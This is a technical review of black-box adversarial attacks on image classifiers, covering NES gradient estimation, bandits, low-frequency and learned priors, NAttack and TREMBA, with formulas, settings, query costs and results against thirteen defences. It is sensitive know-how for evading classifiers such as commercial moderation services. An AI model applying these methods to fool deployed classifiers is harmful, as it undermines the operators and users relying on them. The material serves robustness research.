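# Learned generative priors for query-efficient black-box adversarial attacks

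## How black-box attacks spend queries and what a learned prior can save

In a black-box adversarial attack, the attacker slightly changes an image to make a classifier err, and can submit images and read the outputs but cannot look inside the model. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and the change, which people usually don't notice even when comparing the two images, is called a perturbation. Each submission of an image to the classifier under attack, or target model, is a query. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's weights and can find the effect of every pixel on the output with a single gradient computation. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) reports that fooling a large classifier of that time took as few as ten gradient computations in the white-box setting, but ten thousand to a hundred thousand queries in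 the black-box setting.

Queries take time and money. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gave the example of a commercial image-moderation service that charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand predictions, so an attack of a million queries would cost about $2,400. Slow responses and rate limits add to the time. Much of the later research therefore tries to reduce the number of queries, and one way is to do part of the work offline. Before the first query, the attacker uses models and images already at hand to learn something about which perturbations are likely to succeed. This information is called a prior, and the attacker uses it to search only where success is likely.

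### What the attacker sees and may change

Write $x$ for the original image, $y$ for its correct label and $x'$ for the altered image. The attacker must keep $x'$ close to $x$, and the usual rule is

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

which means that no colour value of any pixel may move by more than $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. With colour values between 0 and 1, a common budget is 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Some attacks limit the Euclidean length of the whole change instead (the $\ell_2$ norm). An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, which is a strictly harder task.

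*Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of twenty attacks, sorts most of them by the information they use. Score-based attacks read the class scores or probabilities returned by each query. Decision-based attacks read only the predicted label. The first prominent one was the Boundary Attack of Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, which starts from an image that the target model already misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original. Transfer-based attacks rely on a surrogate model, a classifier to which the attacker has full access. The attacker runs a white-box attack on the surrogate and submits the result to the target model. The result often fools the target too, a tendency called transfer.

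The number of queries an attack needs depends heavily on how much the classifier reveals in each answer. Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.05 on Inception v3, a 2015 classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. When the attacker could see all class probabilities, the median attack took 11,550 queries and 99.2% succeeded. With only the top label and its probability, the median rose to 49,624. With the label alone, it reached 2.7 million, because the attacker had to construct a substitute for the missing score by adding random noise to the image many times and recording how often the target label still came out. Decision-based attacks, which use only the label, have since come to need far fewer queries. In 2021, Mahmood and Rathbun cited SurFree, which needs 500 or fewer, although it is untargeted, so the two figures are not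 directly comparable.

Transfer-based attacks need very few queries, sometimes only the final submission, but they fail more often. According to *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019), a pure transfer attack fails because it cannot detect and correct the error when the surrogate's gradient leads to a region where the target model still answers correctly. Most attacks with a learned prior therefore take knowledge from surrogates or natural images beforehand, then use queries to correct it.

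### The margin loss

A score-based attack needs a single number that falls as the attack gets closer to success. The usual choice is the margin loss, the score of the true class minus the best score among the others:

$$L(x') = \log F(x')_y - \max_{c \ne y} \log F(x')_c ,$$

where $F(x')_c$ is the probability that the target model assigns to class $c$. The loss is positive while the true class leads and negative once another class has overtaken it. For a targeted attack with wanted label $t$, the attacker minimises $\max_{c \ne t} \log F(x')_c - \log F(x')_t$ instead. Many implementations stop the loss at zero, or at a small constant beyond it, so that an image which already fools the model brings no further reward.

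*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), one of the first widely adopted score-based attacks, took this loss from Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack and added the logarithms. It did so because a well-trained classifier often puts nearly all its probability on one class, and the raw probabilities then hardly change. If the runner-up doubles from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the probability of the true class may drop by only 0.0001, but the margin loss falls by $\log 2$, about 0.69. The logarithms also let the attacker recover Carlini and Wagner's original margin exactly. That margin uses logits, the raw scores that a network computes before it turns them into probabilities, and a black-box attacker usually cannot see those. But each log-probability is the class's logit minus a constant shared by all classes, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits.

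### The NES gradient estimate

To lower the loss $L$, the attacker wants its gradient, which lists how each pixel value affects $L$. Natural evolution strategies (NES) estimate this gradient from loss values alone. Wierstra and colleagues introduced the method for optimisation, and Ilyas and colleagues applied it to black-box attacks.

The method replaces the loss at one image by its average over a cloud of nearby images. Let $p(z \mid x)$ be a Gaussian density centred on $x$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let

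$$J(x) = \int L(z)\, p(z \mid x)\, dz .$$

Only $p$ depends on $x$, so the derivative passes by the unknown function $L$ altogether. Using the identity $\nabla p = p \,\nabla \log p$,

$$\nabla_x J(x) = \int L(z)\, \nabla_x p(z \mid x)\, dz = \mathbb{E}\big[ L(z)\, \nabla_x \log p(z \mid x) \big].$$

For the Gaussian, $\nabla_x \log p(z \mid x) = (z - x)/\sigma^2$. With $z = x + \sigma u$ and $u$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, this is $u/\sigma$, and the gradient becomes

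$$\nabla_x J(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}\big[ L(x + \sigma u)\, u \big].$$

The attacker approximates the expectation with $b$ random directions. Each direction goes in twice, once as $u_i$ and once as $-u_i$, which Ilyas and colleagues call antithetic sampling:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2 \sigma b} \sum_{i=1}^{b} \big[ L(x + \sigma u_i) - L(x - \sigma u_i) \big]\, u_i .$$

This takes $2b$ queries. Pairing them cancels the large constant part of the loss, which carries no information about direction. For small $\sigma$ the bracket is close to $2\sigma\, (u_i \cdot g)$, where $g$ is the true gradient, so the estimate is roughly $\frac{1}{b}\sum (u_i \cdot g)\, u_i$. Each pair of queries measures how much of the gradient lies along one random direction, and the sum combines the measurements.

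The attacker then moves the image a small step against the sign of $\hat g$, clips the result to keep it within the budget, and repeats. The attacker uses the sign because under the $\ell_\infty$ rule every pixel may move by the full step.

Nothing in the derivation requires the centre of the cloud to be an image. As *AdvFlow* (2020) sets it out, the same formula holds for any search distribution $p(x' \mid \psi)$ with parameters $\psi$:

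$$\nabla_\psi J(\psi) = \mathbb{E}\big[ L(x')\, \nabla_\psi \log p(x' \mid \psi) \big].$$

The parameters may describe a point in a latent space, whose codes a generative model or decoder turns into images or perturbations. An attack can then use NES unchanged to search over a few hundred numbers instead of the pixels.

### Why pixels are expensive

The most direct way to obtain a gradient is finite differences. The attacker raises one pixel value slightly, lowers it slightly, compares the two losses, and repeats this for every other value. This takes two queries per coordinate. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so one full gradient requires about 301,000 queries. A 32 by 32 image from the CIFAR-10 benchmark requires 6,144. Chen and colleagues calculated that Inception v3, whose inputs are 299 by 299 pixels, requires 536,406. An attack may need hundreds of gradients.

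They avoided most of those queries by updating only a small random batch of coordinates at a time. NES saves queries by letting the attacker stop after any number of random directions. But Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* that the number of random directions needed for a given gradient accuracy also grows in proportion to the dimension, with larger constants than for finite differences. They concluded that random directions have no advantage in standard optimisation.

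Attacks can still succeed with very inaccurate gradients. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) gave a white-box attack the correct sign for a random 20% of the coordinates and random signs for the rest. Half of the random signs are right by chance, so about 60% of all signs agreed with the true gradient. A single step with a budget of 0.05 changed the predicted label of more than 60% of the ImageNet images. The median NES attack uses 11,550 queries in total, about a forty-sixth of the number needed to compute one two-sided finite-difference gradient on the same model.

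How poor is the estimate from a handful of directions? The cosine of the angle between $\hat g$ and $g$ is a good measure, since a short step of fixed length along $\hat g$ lowers the loss in proportion to it. The figures in the example below are original arithmetic and not a published result. Take $g$ to have length 1. With $b$ Gaussian directions in $d$ dimensions, the estimate has an expected component of 1 along $g$ and an expected squared length of $(b + d + 1)/b$, so that

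$$\cos^2 \approx \frac{b}{b + d + 1}.$$

A theorem by Cheng and colleagues supports the formula. For unit-length directions spread evenly over a sphere, the theorem gives $b/(b + d - 1)$, which is the same in practice.

With $b = 20$, which takes 40 queries using antithetic pairs, the cosine in the full pixel space ($d = 150{,}528$) is about 0.012, almost a right angle. In a 512-dimensional space it is about 0.19, roughly seventeen times larger.

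The second number is too generous, though, because the 512 dimensions will not contain the whole gradient. If they hold a share $\rho$ of its squared length, the squared cosine shrinks by that factor. The smaller space then pays only if

$$\rho > \frac{b + 512 + 1}{b + 150{,}528 + 1},$$

which for $b = 20$ is about 0.35%. That sounds like a very low bar, but 512 directions picked at random out of 150,528 already hold 0.34% on average. So a random subspace gains nothing, and one that is only moderately better than random gains a lot. If the space holds 5% of the squared length, twenty directions give a cosine of about 0.043, and in pixel space the attacker would need about 283 directions to match it.

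The advantage does not last for ever. The cosine can never exceed $\sqrt{\rho}$, about 0.22 in the 5% case, however many queries the attacker spends, and the bar for $\rho$ rises with the number of directions. At ten thousand it stands at about 6.5%. A small space is therefore most useful to an attacker with few queries to spend. (The argument treats the loss as linear and measures steps by Euclidean length, so it is a guide to orders of magnitude for the sign-based steps above.)

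### Priors made by hand

The earliest priors came from general knowledge about photographs. Chen and colleagues optimised a noise image of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it to the size of the input, which cut the number of variables from 268,203 to 3,072. But in one targeted attack on a picture of a bagel, this smaller space contained no solution. They therefore started with a coarse space and enlarged it whenever progress stalled, using the results of the failed coarse attempt to choose which parts of the picture to query next.

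*Prior Convictions* gave a theoretical reason to look for more prior knowledge about gradients. Ilyas and colleagues treated the attack as an estimation problem, in which the attacker uses a limited number of loss values to find the unit vector whose expected inner product with the true gradient is largest. They proved that when queries are few compared with dimensions, NES comes very close to the least-squares solution, and that least squares is optimal in a standard statistical sense. Better sampling alone could therefore save few additional queries. The proof assumes that the gradient could be any vector, so further savings had to come from knowledge of which gradients actually occur.

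The Bandits attack uses two facts about gradients. Gradients at successive steps of an attack are similar, with a cosine of about 0.9 at the usual step size. Gradients at neighbouring pixels are also similar, so averaging a gradient over square tiles leaves its direction much the same. Bandits keeps a running guess $v$ of the gradient. In each round, the attacker draws one random direction $u$, queries the target model with the image moved slightly along $v + \delta u$ and along $v - \delta u$, and shifts $v$ towards the better of the two. The attacker then moves the image a step along $v$ and carries $v$ over to the next round. Each step takes two queries for the estimate, whereas NES estimates the gradient from scratch each time. Because neighbouring pixels have similar gradients, $v$ has only one entry per tile, which reduces its dimension by a factor of $k^2$ for tiles of $k$ by $k$ pixels.

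NES and bandits were compared on 10,000 ImageNet images, using untargeted attacks on Inception v3 with a limit of 10,000 queries. With $\ell_\infty$-bounded perturbations, NES failed on 22.2% of images. Bandits failed on 11.6% when it carried its gradient estimate over between steps, and on 4.6% when it also used tiles. On the images NES solved, the average number of queries fell from 1,735 with NES to 1,214 and 703 with the two versions of bandits. Averaging over each attack's own successes would be misleading because the better attack also solves harder images. For $\ell_2$ perturbations, the bandits paper claims a fivefold saving on the images NES solved, but its table lists 2,938 queries against 999, a factor of 2.9.

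Guo and colleagues chose the space by frequency. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, writes an image as a sum of waves from coarse to fine. They drew random values for the coarsest waves only, set the others to zero, and transformed the result back into a smooth noise image. To see how much this restriction gives away, they ran a white-box attack on ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier from the middle of the 2010s, within smaller and smaller bands:

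| Share of frequencies kept along each axis | Dimensions | Attacks that succeed | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 0.000028 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 0.000069 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 0.000161 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 0.000156 |

A sixty-fourth of the dimensions is enough to find an adversarial example for every image, but the perturbation has about 2.5 times the squared error. With 147 dimensions, even a white-box attack finds no adversarial example for nearly half of the images, so more queries would not help on those. Black-box attacks saved fewer queries than the table might suggest. Using half the frequencies along each axis, and so a quarter of the dimensions, cut the median for the targeted NES attack from 22,389 queries to 12,444. The Boundary Attack saved a larger share, going from 4,020 queries to 1,128.

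Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested whether the gain comes from low frequencies in particular or from any small search space. They compared low frequency bands with middle, high and random ones that had the same number of components, and the low band always performed best. This agrees with the arithmetic above, since a small space helps only if it contains more than its proportional share of the gradient. The effect disappeared on CIFAR-10, where the images are too small to have a wide range of frequencies, so a hand-made prior of this sort may not hold for data other than large photographs. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) presents theoretical and empirical evidence that adversarial perturbations are intrinsically low-rank, meaning that a small number of basic patterns can express them, and makes black-box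 attacks more efficient by restricting the search to that subspace.

### What an attacker can learn instead

Smoothness and repetition are priors that stay the same for every classifier. An attacker with a few surrogate models and a set of images can learn much more specific priors, and attacks that use this approach differ mainly in what is learned.

A learned prior can save queries by choosing where the search starts. In *NATTACK*, Li, Li and colleagues (2019) train a network to predict a promising starting point from the clean image. They produce its training examples by first running their own attack on many other images. A good starting point reduces the number of steps the search needs, but each step still uses as many queries as it would without the network.

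The attacker can also learn which space to search. A generator or decoder turns a short code into a perturbation or a complete image, and NES runs on the code. The dimension argument still applies, but the space is now curved, so the share $\rho$ depends on the directions in which the output can move from the current code. It may be high for one image and low for the next. A learned space can match the patterns that fool classifiers much more closely than a band of frequencies can. It has the same weakness as the last row of the table, because the search cannot find anything the generator cannot produce.

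The attacker can instead learn which direction to try. *Query-Efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) trains a network on the gradients of several known classifiers to predict a gradient for a new image. During the attack, the network is corrected at intervals using finite differences on a few selected pixels of the target model's input. P-RGF, by Cheng and colleagues, biases random directions towards a surrogate's gradient. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) extends this idea to attackers who see only labels, combining gradients from one or more surrogates with random directions. It measures the surrogate directions more precisely than the random ones because the attacker cannot know in advance how closely a surrogate agrees with the target model. A direction prior still allows the attack to search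 the whole pixel space, so a bad prediction wastes queries but doesn't rule out success.

Query counts don't include the offline work of training a generator or gradient predictor. This training takes data, computing time and usually several surrogate models, so it makes most sense for an attacker who plans to reuse the trained model on many images.

Priors from surrogates also depend on transfer, and one defence weakens it. In adversarial training, the defender attacks the classifier during its own training and teaches it to give the correct label anyway. Formally, the defender looks for weights $w$ that solve

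$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_w(x + \delta),\, y\big) \Big],$$

where $f_w$ is the classifier, $\delta$ a perturbation within the budget and $\mathcal{L}$ the ordinary training loss, which is high when the classifier is wrong. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. Li and colleagues attacked thirteen defences published in 2018 and 2019 and found adversarial training still among the best of them. When they took adversarial examples that had beaten one defended model and tried them on the others, most failed, although such examples often carry over between undefended models. An attacker who learns a prior from ordinary classifiers may therefore find it a poor guide to an adversarially trained one.

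## NAttack: a distribution of perturbations fitted to each image

An NES attack adjusts a single altered image step by step towards an error. NAttack (Li et al., 2019) instead adjusts a probability distribution over altered images until a random draw from it is likely to fool the target model. The attacker uses queries to fit this distribution from scratch for every image, and the only learned prior is an optional network that predicts where to start. Later attacks kept NAttack's search procedure but replaced its hand-made mapping from codes to images with a learned one.

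### Minimising an average loss

Let $S$ be the set of images within the perturbation budget of $x$, and let $f$ be the loss. The NES attack looks for a single image in $S$ with a low loss. NAttack looks for the parameters $\theta$ of a distribution $\pi_S$ over the same set:

$$\min_\theta J(\theta) = \int_S f(x')\, \pi_S(x' \mid \theta)\, dx'.$$

Li and colleagues made this change because some networks, especially defended ones, are not smooth functions of their input, so the gradient at a single image may be useless. In an extreme case with one pixel, the loss might be 1 below some value $a$ and 0 above it. The gradient is then zero everywhere except at the jump, so it gives no direction. But the average loss under a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ is $\Phi\big((a-\mu)/\sigma\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function. This average falls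 steadily as $\mu$ rises, so its gradient gives the attacker a direction, provided that $a$ lies within a few $\sigma$ of $\mu$.

NES also averages the loss over a Gaussian cloud, so the two attacks are closer than this contrast suggests, but they use the average differently. NES uses it to estimate the gradient at one point, which calls for a narrow cloud. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), an independent comparison of fifteen attacks, ran NES with a standard deviation of 0.001. NAttack minimises the average itself, so its cloud can be wide, and Li and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.1.

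### The algorithm step by step

The distribution starts as a Gaussian over codes $z$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The attacker picks $\sigma$ by trying several values and then fits only the mean. Each step runs as follows:

1. Draw $b$ vectors $u_i$ from a standard normal distribution and form the codes $z_i = \mu + \sigma u_i$.
2. Turn each code into an image, $g(z_i) = \tfrac12\big(\tanh(g_0(z_i)) + 1\big)$. For CIFAR-10, $g_0$ leaves the code unchanged. For ImageNet, the code has 32 by 32 positions with three colours each, and $g_0$ enlarges it to full size by bilinear interpolation.
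3. Project the image into the budget by clipping every entry of $g(z_i) - x$ to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ and adding the result to $x$.
4. Query the target model with all $b$ images and compute their margin losses $f_i$, stopped at zero.
5. Standardise the losses, $\hat f_i = (f_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$.
6. Move the mean: $\mu \leftarrow \mu - \dfrac{\eta}{b\sigma} \sum_i \hat f_i\, u_i$.

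Afterwards the attacker draws images from the fitted distribution until one fools the target model. The default settings were $b = 300$, a learning rate of $\eta = 0.008$ and at most 600 steps.

The tanh keeps every colour value between 0 and 1. It also scales the noise by brightness, since the slope of the mapping at colour value $x$ is $2x(1-x)$. A standard deviation of 0.1 in the code becomes 0.05 for a mid-grey pixel but about 0.01 for a nearly black one. With a budget of 0.031 and the mean at the clean image, more than half of the draws for a mid-grey pixel land outside the budget, so the projection is active from the first step.

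The NES attack measures losses at nearby images that may lie outside the budget, and projects only after taking a step. NAttack projects each sample before measuring its loss, so every loss belongs to an image the attacker could actually use. Once the mean for a pixel has moved well past the limit, nearly every draw clips to the same value, and the pixel is effectively fixed. The distribution of clipped images can therefore narrow even though $\sigma$ never changes.

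Standardising the losses removes their constant part, as antithetic pairs do in NES, and makes the step length independent of the scale of the loss. Li and colleagues found that a constant learning rate then worked well.

By the formula in the previous section, 300 random directions in 3,072 dimensions give an estimate with a cosine of about 0.30 to the true gradient. In the 268,203 dimensions of an Inception v3 input, the cosine would be 0.03. The coarse grid can therefore help a great deal on ImageNet, to the extent that coarse patterns can fool the classifier. It is the same kind of hand-made smoothness prior that Chen and colleagues used in ZOO. A CIFAR-10 image already has 3,072 values, so the grid does not reduce the search space there.

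### The learned starting point

The attacker trains only one component beforehand, a regression network that takes the clean image and outputs a starting mean $\mu_0$. Li and colleagues adapted it from an image segmentation network, changing the last two layers to output a 32 by 32 colour perturbation. They trained it on pairs of clean and adversarial images to predict the offset between the two in the space of the codes, with squared error as the loss.

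They tested NAttack with and without the network on 100 ImageNet images, against a defence that randomly resizes and pads each input, using 40 samples a step. With the network, the average time to find an adversarial example fell from 70.77 to 48.22 seconds, and the success rate rose from 82% to 91.9%. Because the network only reduces the number of steps, a third less time should mean roughly a third fewer queries. The averages cover only images on which the attack succeeded. Since the attack succeeded on more images with the network, probably including harder ones, the reduction on any given image may be larger than a third.

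Li and colleagues do not specify which classifier they attacked to produce the training pairs, so it is less clear how many queries the pairs required. If they attacked the target model, the offline work used queries too. At 40 samples per step and 100 steps per image, a thousand pairs would take four million queries. If they attacked a surrogate, the prediction depends on transfer, which their own tests give some reason to doubt. Adversarial examples from NAttack transferred to other defended models less often than those from a white-box attack. They attributed this difference to the white-box attack's access to gradients.

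### Thirteen defences

The main experiment covered thirteen defences, nine on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified images on which each untargeted attack succeeded. BPDA is a white-box attack that uses an approximate gradient where a defence hides or destroys the true one.

| Defence | Main idea | BPDA (white-box) | NES | NAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
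| Adversarial training | Train on attacked images | 46.9 | 40.3 | 47.9 |
| Adv-BNN | The same, with random weights | 48.3 | – | 75.3 |
| Therm-Adv | The same, with recoded colour values | 76.1 | 42.3 | 91.2 |
| Guided denoiser (ImageNet) | Remove the perturbation with a network | 100 | – | 95.5 |
| Randomization (ImageNet) | Resize and pad at random | 100 | 45.9 | 96.5 |
| Cas-Adv | Adversarial training in stages | 85.0 | 68.4 | 97.7 |
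| Adv-GAN | Adversarial training against a generator | 48.9 | 53.7 | 98.3 |
| LID | Use the local geometry of the data | 95.0 | 95.7 | 100 |
| Therm | Recode the colour values | 100 | 96.5 | 100 |
| SAP | Drop neurons at random | 100 | 96.2 | 100 |
| RSE | Add noise inside the network, combine predictions | – | – | 100 |
| Input transformation (ImageNet) | Crop, rescale or compress | 100 | 66.5 | 100 |
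| Pixel deflection (ImageNet) | Replace random pixels with neighbours | 97.0 | 8.5 | 100 |

NAttack reached a 100% success rate on six defences and more than 90% on another five. Several of these defences worked by making gradients unavailable or unreliable, which does little to stop an attack that does not use the gradient at a point. NAttack succeeded on fewer than half of the images against adversarial training, which changes how the classifier responds to perturbations. Not every defence labelled as adversarial training protected this well, though, as the results for Cas-Adv and Adv-GAN show.

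The high success rates do not correspond to a fixed number of queries. The default settings broke most defences on every image and the others on about 90% of images. Li and colleagues then adjusted the learning rate and sample size for the remaining images. The perturbation budgets are also uncertain for four defences, because the paper and its code repository give different limits for Cas-Adv, Adv-GAN, input transformation and pixel deflection. The limit for pixel deflection is 0.015 in the paper and 0.031 in the repository, and the larger limit would make the attack considerably easier.

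To find out which changes mattered, Li and colleagues added NAttack's components to the NES attack one at a time, on two CIFAR-10 defences:

| Version | Therm-Adv | SAP |
|---|---|---|
| NES attack | 42.3% | 96.2% |
| With the projection inside the loss | 54.7% | 97.7% |
| With the tanh mapping as well | 83.3% | 98.9% |
| With standardised losses as well | 90.9% | 100% |
| NAttack | 91.2% | 100% |

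The largest gain on Therm-Adv, 28.6 points, came with the tanh mapping. A smaller search space cannot explain this gain, because both defences run on CIFAR-10, where the mapping did not reduce the number of dimensions. The gain measured for each change may depend on the order in which the changes were added. Still, NES with three fairly modest changes came within 0.3 points of NAttack. Most of the benefit seems to come from these practical choices, and little from using a distribution, since NES already averaged over one.

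### What the attack costs in queries

Every sample is a query, so the default settings of 600 steps and 300 samples per step allow at most $600 \times 300 = 180{,}000$ queries per image. Li and colleagues write that a good starting point often led to success in fewer than 100 steps, but 100 steps still use 30,000 queries. At the price that Ilyas and colleagues quoted, 30,000 queries would cost $72 and 180,000 would cost $432. The maximum of 180,000 queries would also be enough to compute 29 full finite-difference gradients on CIFAR-10.

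NAttack at these settings is therefore hard to call query-efficient in absolute terms, but Li and colleagues' query curves support a comparative claim. For six defences, they plotted the average number of queries per successful image, on a logarithmic scale, against the success rate. NAttack needed fewer queries than NES at most success rates, and its lead grew as the rate rose. On SAP, it was ahead only above 80%. A second set of curves, plotted against the number of steps, shows that NAttack eventually reaches 100% success on both SAP and the undefended classifier. It gets there much more slowly on SAP, so the defence still has some value against an attacker with a limited number of queries.

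The sample size of 300 turned out to be far more than undefended models require. Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Query Efficiency of Black-box Adversarial Attack*, reran the attack with 30 to 100 samples a step and a budget of 0.05. They compared it with the NES attack and with NP-Attack, their own method. All success rates behind these averages were at least 98%:

| Average queries | NES | NAttack | NP-Attack |
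|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 857 | 183 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 616 | 1,151 | 589 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 3,985 | 2,075 | 867 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 33,360 | 14,229 | 8,001 |

An average of 183 queries is about six steps of 30 samples, and less than one step at the original setting. Tightening the perturbation budget to 0.031 raised the average to 335 on the same type of network, which is still small. But NAttack did not always need fewer queries than NES, the other older attack. NES needed about half as many for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it needed 2,549 to NAttack's 4,357. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the bandits attack took only 1,165 queries.

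NP-Attack adds a learned prior to the same search. Bai and colleagues kept the Gaussian samples and the update of the mean but replaced the tanh mapping with the decoder of a neural process, a network that learns to reconstruct an image from the positions and values of its pixels. They trained it on clean images only, which took 45 hours on one graphics card for CIFAR-10. NP-Attack used between 44% and 58% fewer queries than NAttack across the four rows.

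A learned decoder can evidently save queries by shaping the random changes, even when it enlarges the search space. The version in the table searches over 393,216 numbers, 128 for each of the 3,072 colour values. Another version, which searches over only 128 numbers shared by the whole image, needed more queries in the untargeted CIFAR-10 test, 144 instead of 94.

### Adversarially trained models since 2019

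Dong and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with 100 samples per step, a limit of 20,000 queries and a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), and reported each classifier's accuracy under attack. NAttack reduced the adversarially trained model's accuracy from 87.3% to 48.6%, succeeding on about 44% of the images the model had classified correctly. It reduced the accuracy of TRADES, a later variant of adversarial training, from 84.9% to 55.8%, a success rate of about 34%. The NES attack left the two models at 65.5% and 66.7%. A white-box attack with twenty exact gradient steps left them at 48.3% and 56.8%, so NAttack did about as well without access to the weights.

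The same benchmark casts doubt on the 100% success that Li and colleagues reported against RSE, the defence that adds random noise inside the network. In the benchmark, RSE's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 48.6%. The reason for the gap isn't certain, because the two groups' RSE models had different accuracies on clean images and the query limits also differed. Dong and colleagues suggested that random predictions make the search directions unreliable, and an attacker with a higher query limit could average out more of that noise.

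In 2020, *AdvFlow* tested NAttack on three newer forms of adversarial training, again on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. NAttack was limited to 10,000 queries and used only 20 samples a step, which lowers its query counts considerably. It succeeded on 36.9% to 39.0% of images against the defended models, compared with 100% against the undefended classifier. Bandits came within two percentage points of NAttack on all three defended models, so the advantage NAttack had shown on other defences almost disappeared.

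More queries would probably not have raised NAttack's success rate much on the original adversarially trained model. AutoAttack, which combines three white-box attacks and one black-box attack, has since become the standard robustness test, according to *Does simple trump complex?* (2025). *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, lists a model from the same defence with 87.14% accuracy on clean images and 44.04% under attack. AutoAttack therefore succeeded on 49% of the images the model had classified correctly, while NAttack had reached 47.9% on a sample of 1,000 images. A better prior can still save queries on such a model, but it can raise the success rate very little.

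Attacks that rely mainly on surrogates have done much worse against defended models. In *RobustBlack* (2024), none of the nine black-box attacks reported, most of them transfer-based, succeeded on more than 3.6% of images against a robust ResNet-50. The setting differs from the CIFAR-10 tests, so the percentages are not directly comparable with NAttack's. But they fit the earlier finding that perturbations rarely transfer to adversarially trained models, so an attacker has to learn most of what works from the target's outputs.

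## TREMBA: searching the code of a perturbation generator

NAttack turns codes into images with a fixed formula. An attacker can instead train a decoder and search over its codes. How many queries this saves depends on what the decoder is trained to do. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) trained its decoder to reconstruct photographs, which saved very few queries on ImageNet. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-Based Embedding* (Huang and Zhang, 2019) introduced TREMBA, an attack whose decoder is trained to fool classifiers. TREMBA needed roughly a tenth as many queries as NES for targeted attacks on the ImageNet classifiers of the time.

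### AutoZOOM's reconstruction autoencoder

An autoencoder has two halves. An encoder compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from that code. Tu and colleagues trained one offline on unlabelled images, none of which they later attacked, to make the reconstructions as close to the originals as possible. For the attack they kept only the decoder $D$ and added its output to the clean image:

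$$x' = x + D(\delta').$$

The attacker then searches over the code $\delta'$ instead of the pixels. The idea came from an earlier observation that a perturbation that pushes a classifier towards a class often contains a faint pattern resembling an object of that class. A decoder trained on photographs should be able to produce such patterns.

The search is a modified version of ZOO. Where ZOO measures the slope of the loss one coordinate at a time, AutoZOOM measures it along one random direction $u$ through the whole code:

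$$\hat g = \frac{f(\delta' + \beta u) - f(\delta')}{\beta}\, u,$$

where $f$ is the attack's loss and $\beta$ a small step. This takes two queries. After the first success, the attacker averages over several directions per step to make the perturbation smaller. AutoZOOM has no fixed perturbation budget and instead adds the size of the perturbation to the loss.

Tu and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 50 ImageNet images against Inception v3, with a code about 1.15% the size of the image. They tried both searches with the autoencoder and with plain bilinear interpolation, which needs no training:

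| Search | Decoder | Success | Average queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Interpolation | 76% | 2,226,405 |
| ZOO | Autoencoder | 92% | 1,588,920 |
| AutoZOOM | Interpolation | 100% | 14,229 |
| AutoZOOM | Autoencoder | 100% | 13,525 |

Nearly all of the reduction in queries came from the new gradient estimate, and adding the autoencoder saved another 5%. The autoencoder helped more on CIFAR-10, where the best average fell from 624 queries to 259. Tu and colleagues nevertheless recommended interpolation for practical robustness testing because it is easier to set up.

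Reconstruction training teaches a decoder to reproduce patterns that are common in photographs, whether or not they affect a classifier. That may be why it helped so little on ImageNet. However, NP-Attack's decoder was also trained only on clean images, and the attack used about half as many queries as NAttack.

### Training a generator to fool surrogates

TREMBA also has an encoder $E$ and a decoder $D$, which together form a generator of perturbations. The code for an image is $z = E(x)$, and the perturbation is

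$$\delta = \varepsilon \tanh\big(D(z)\big).$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, no colour value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. Unlike in NAttack, the attacker therefore never has to clip a perturbation to keep it within the budget.

The difference from AutoZOOM lies in the training loss. Huang and Zhang add the perturbation to the image, submit the result to a surrogate model, and train the generator to make the surrogate err. With $F_s$ for the surrogate's logits, the loss for an untargeted attack is

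$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) = \max\Big( F_s(x+\delta)_y - \max_{j \ne y} F_s(x+\delta)_j,\; -\kappa \Big).$$

This is the margin loss with a floor at $-\kappa$. A targeted attack uses the targeted version, with target label $t$ and the same floor. The attacker has the surrogate's weights, so the gradient passes back through the surrogate into the decoder and encoder. Training therefore uses no queries to the target model.

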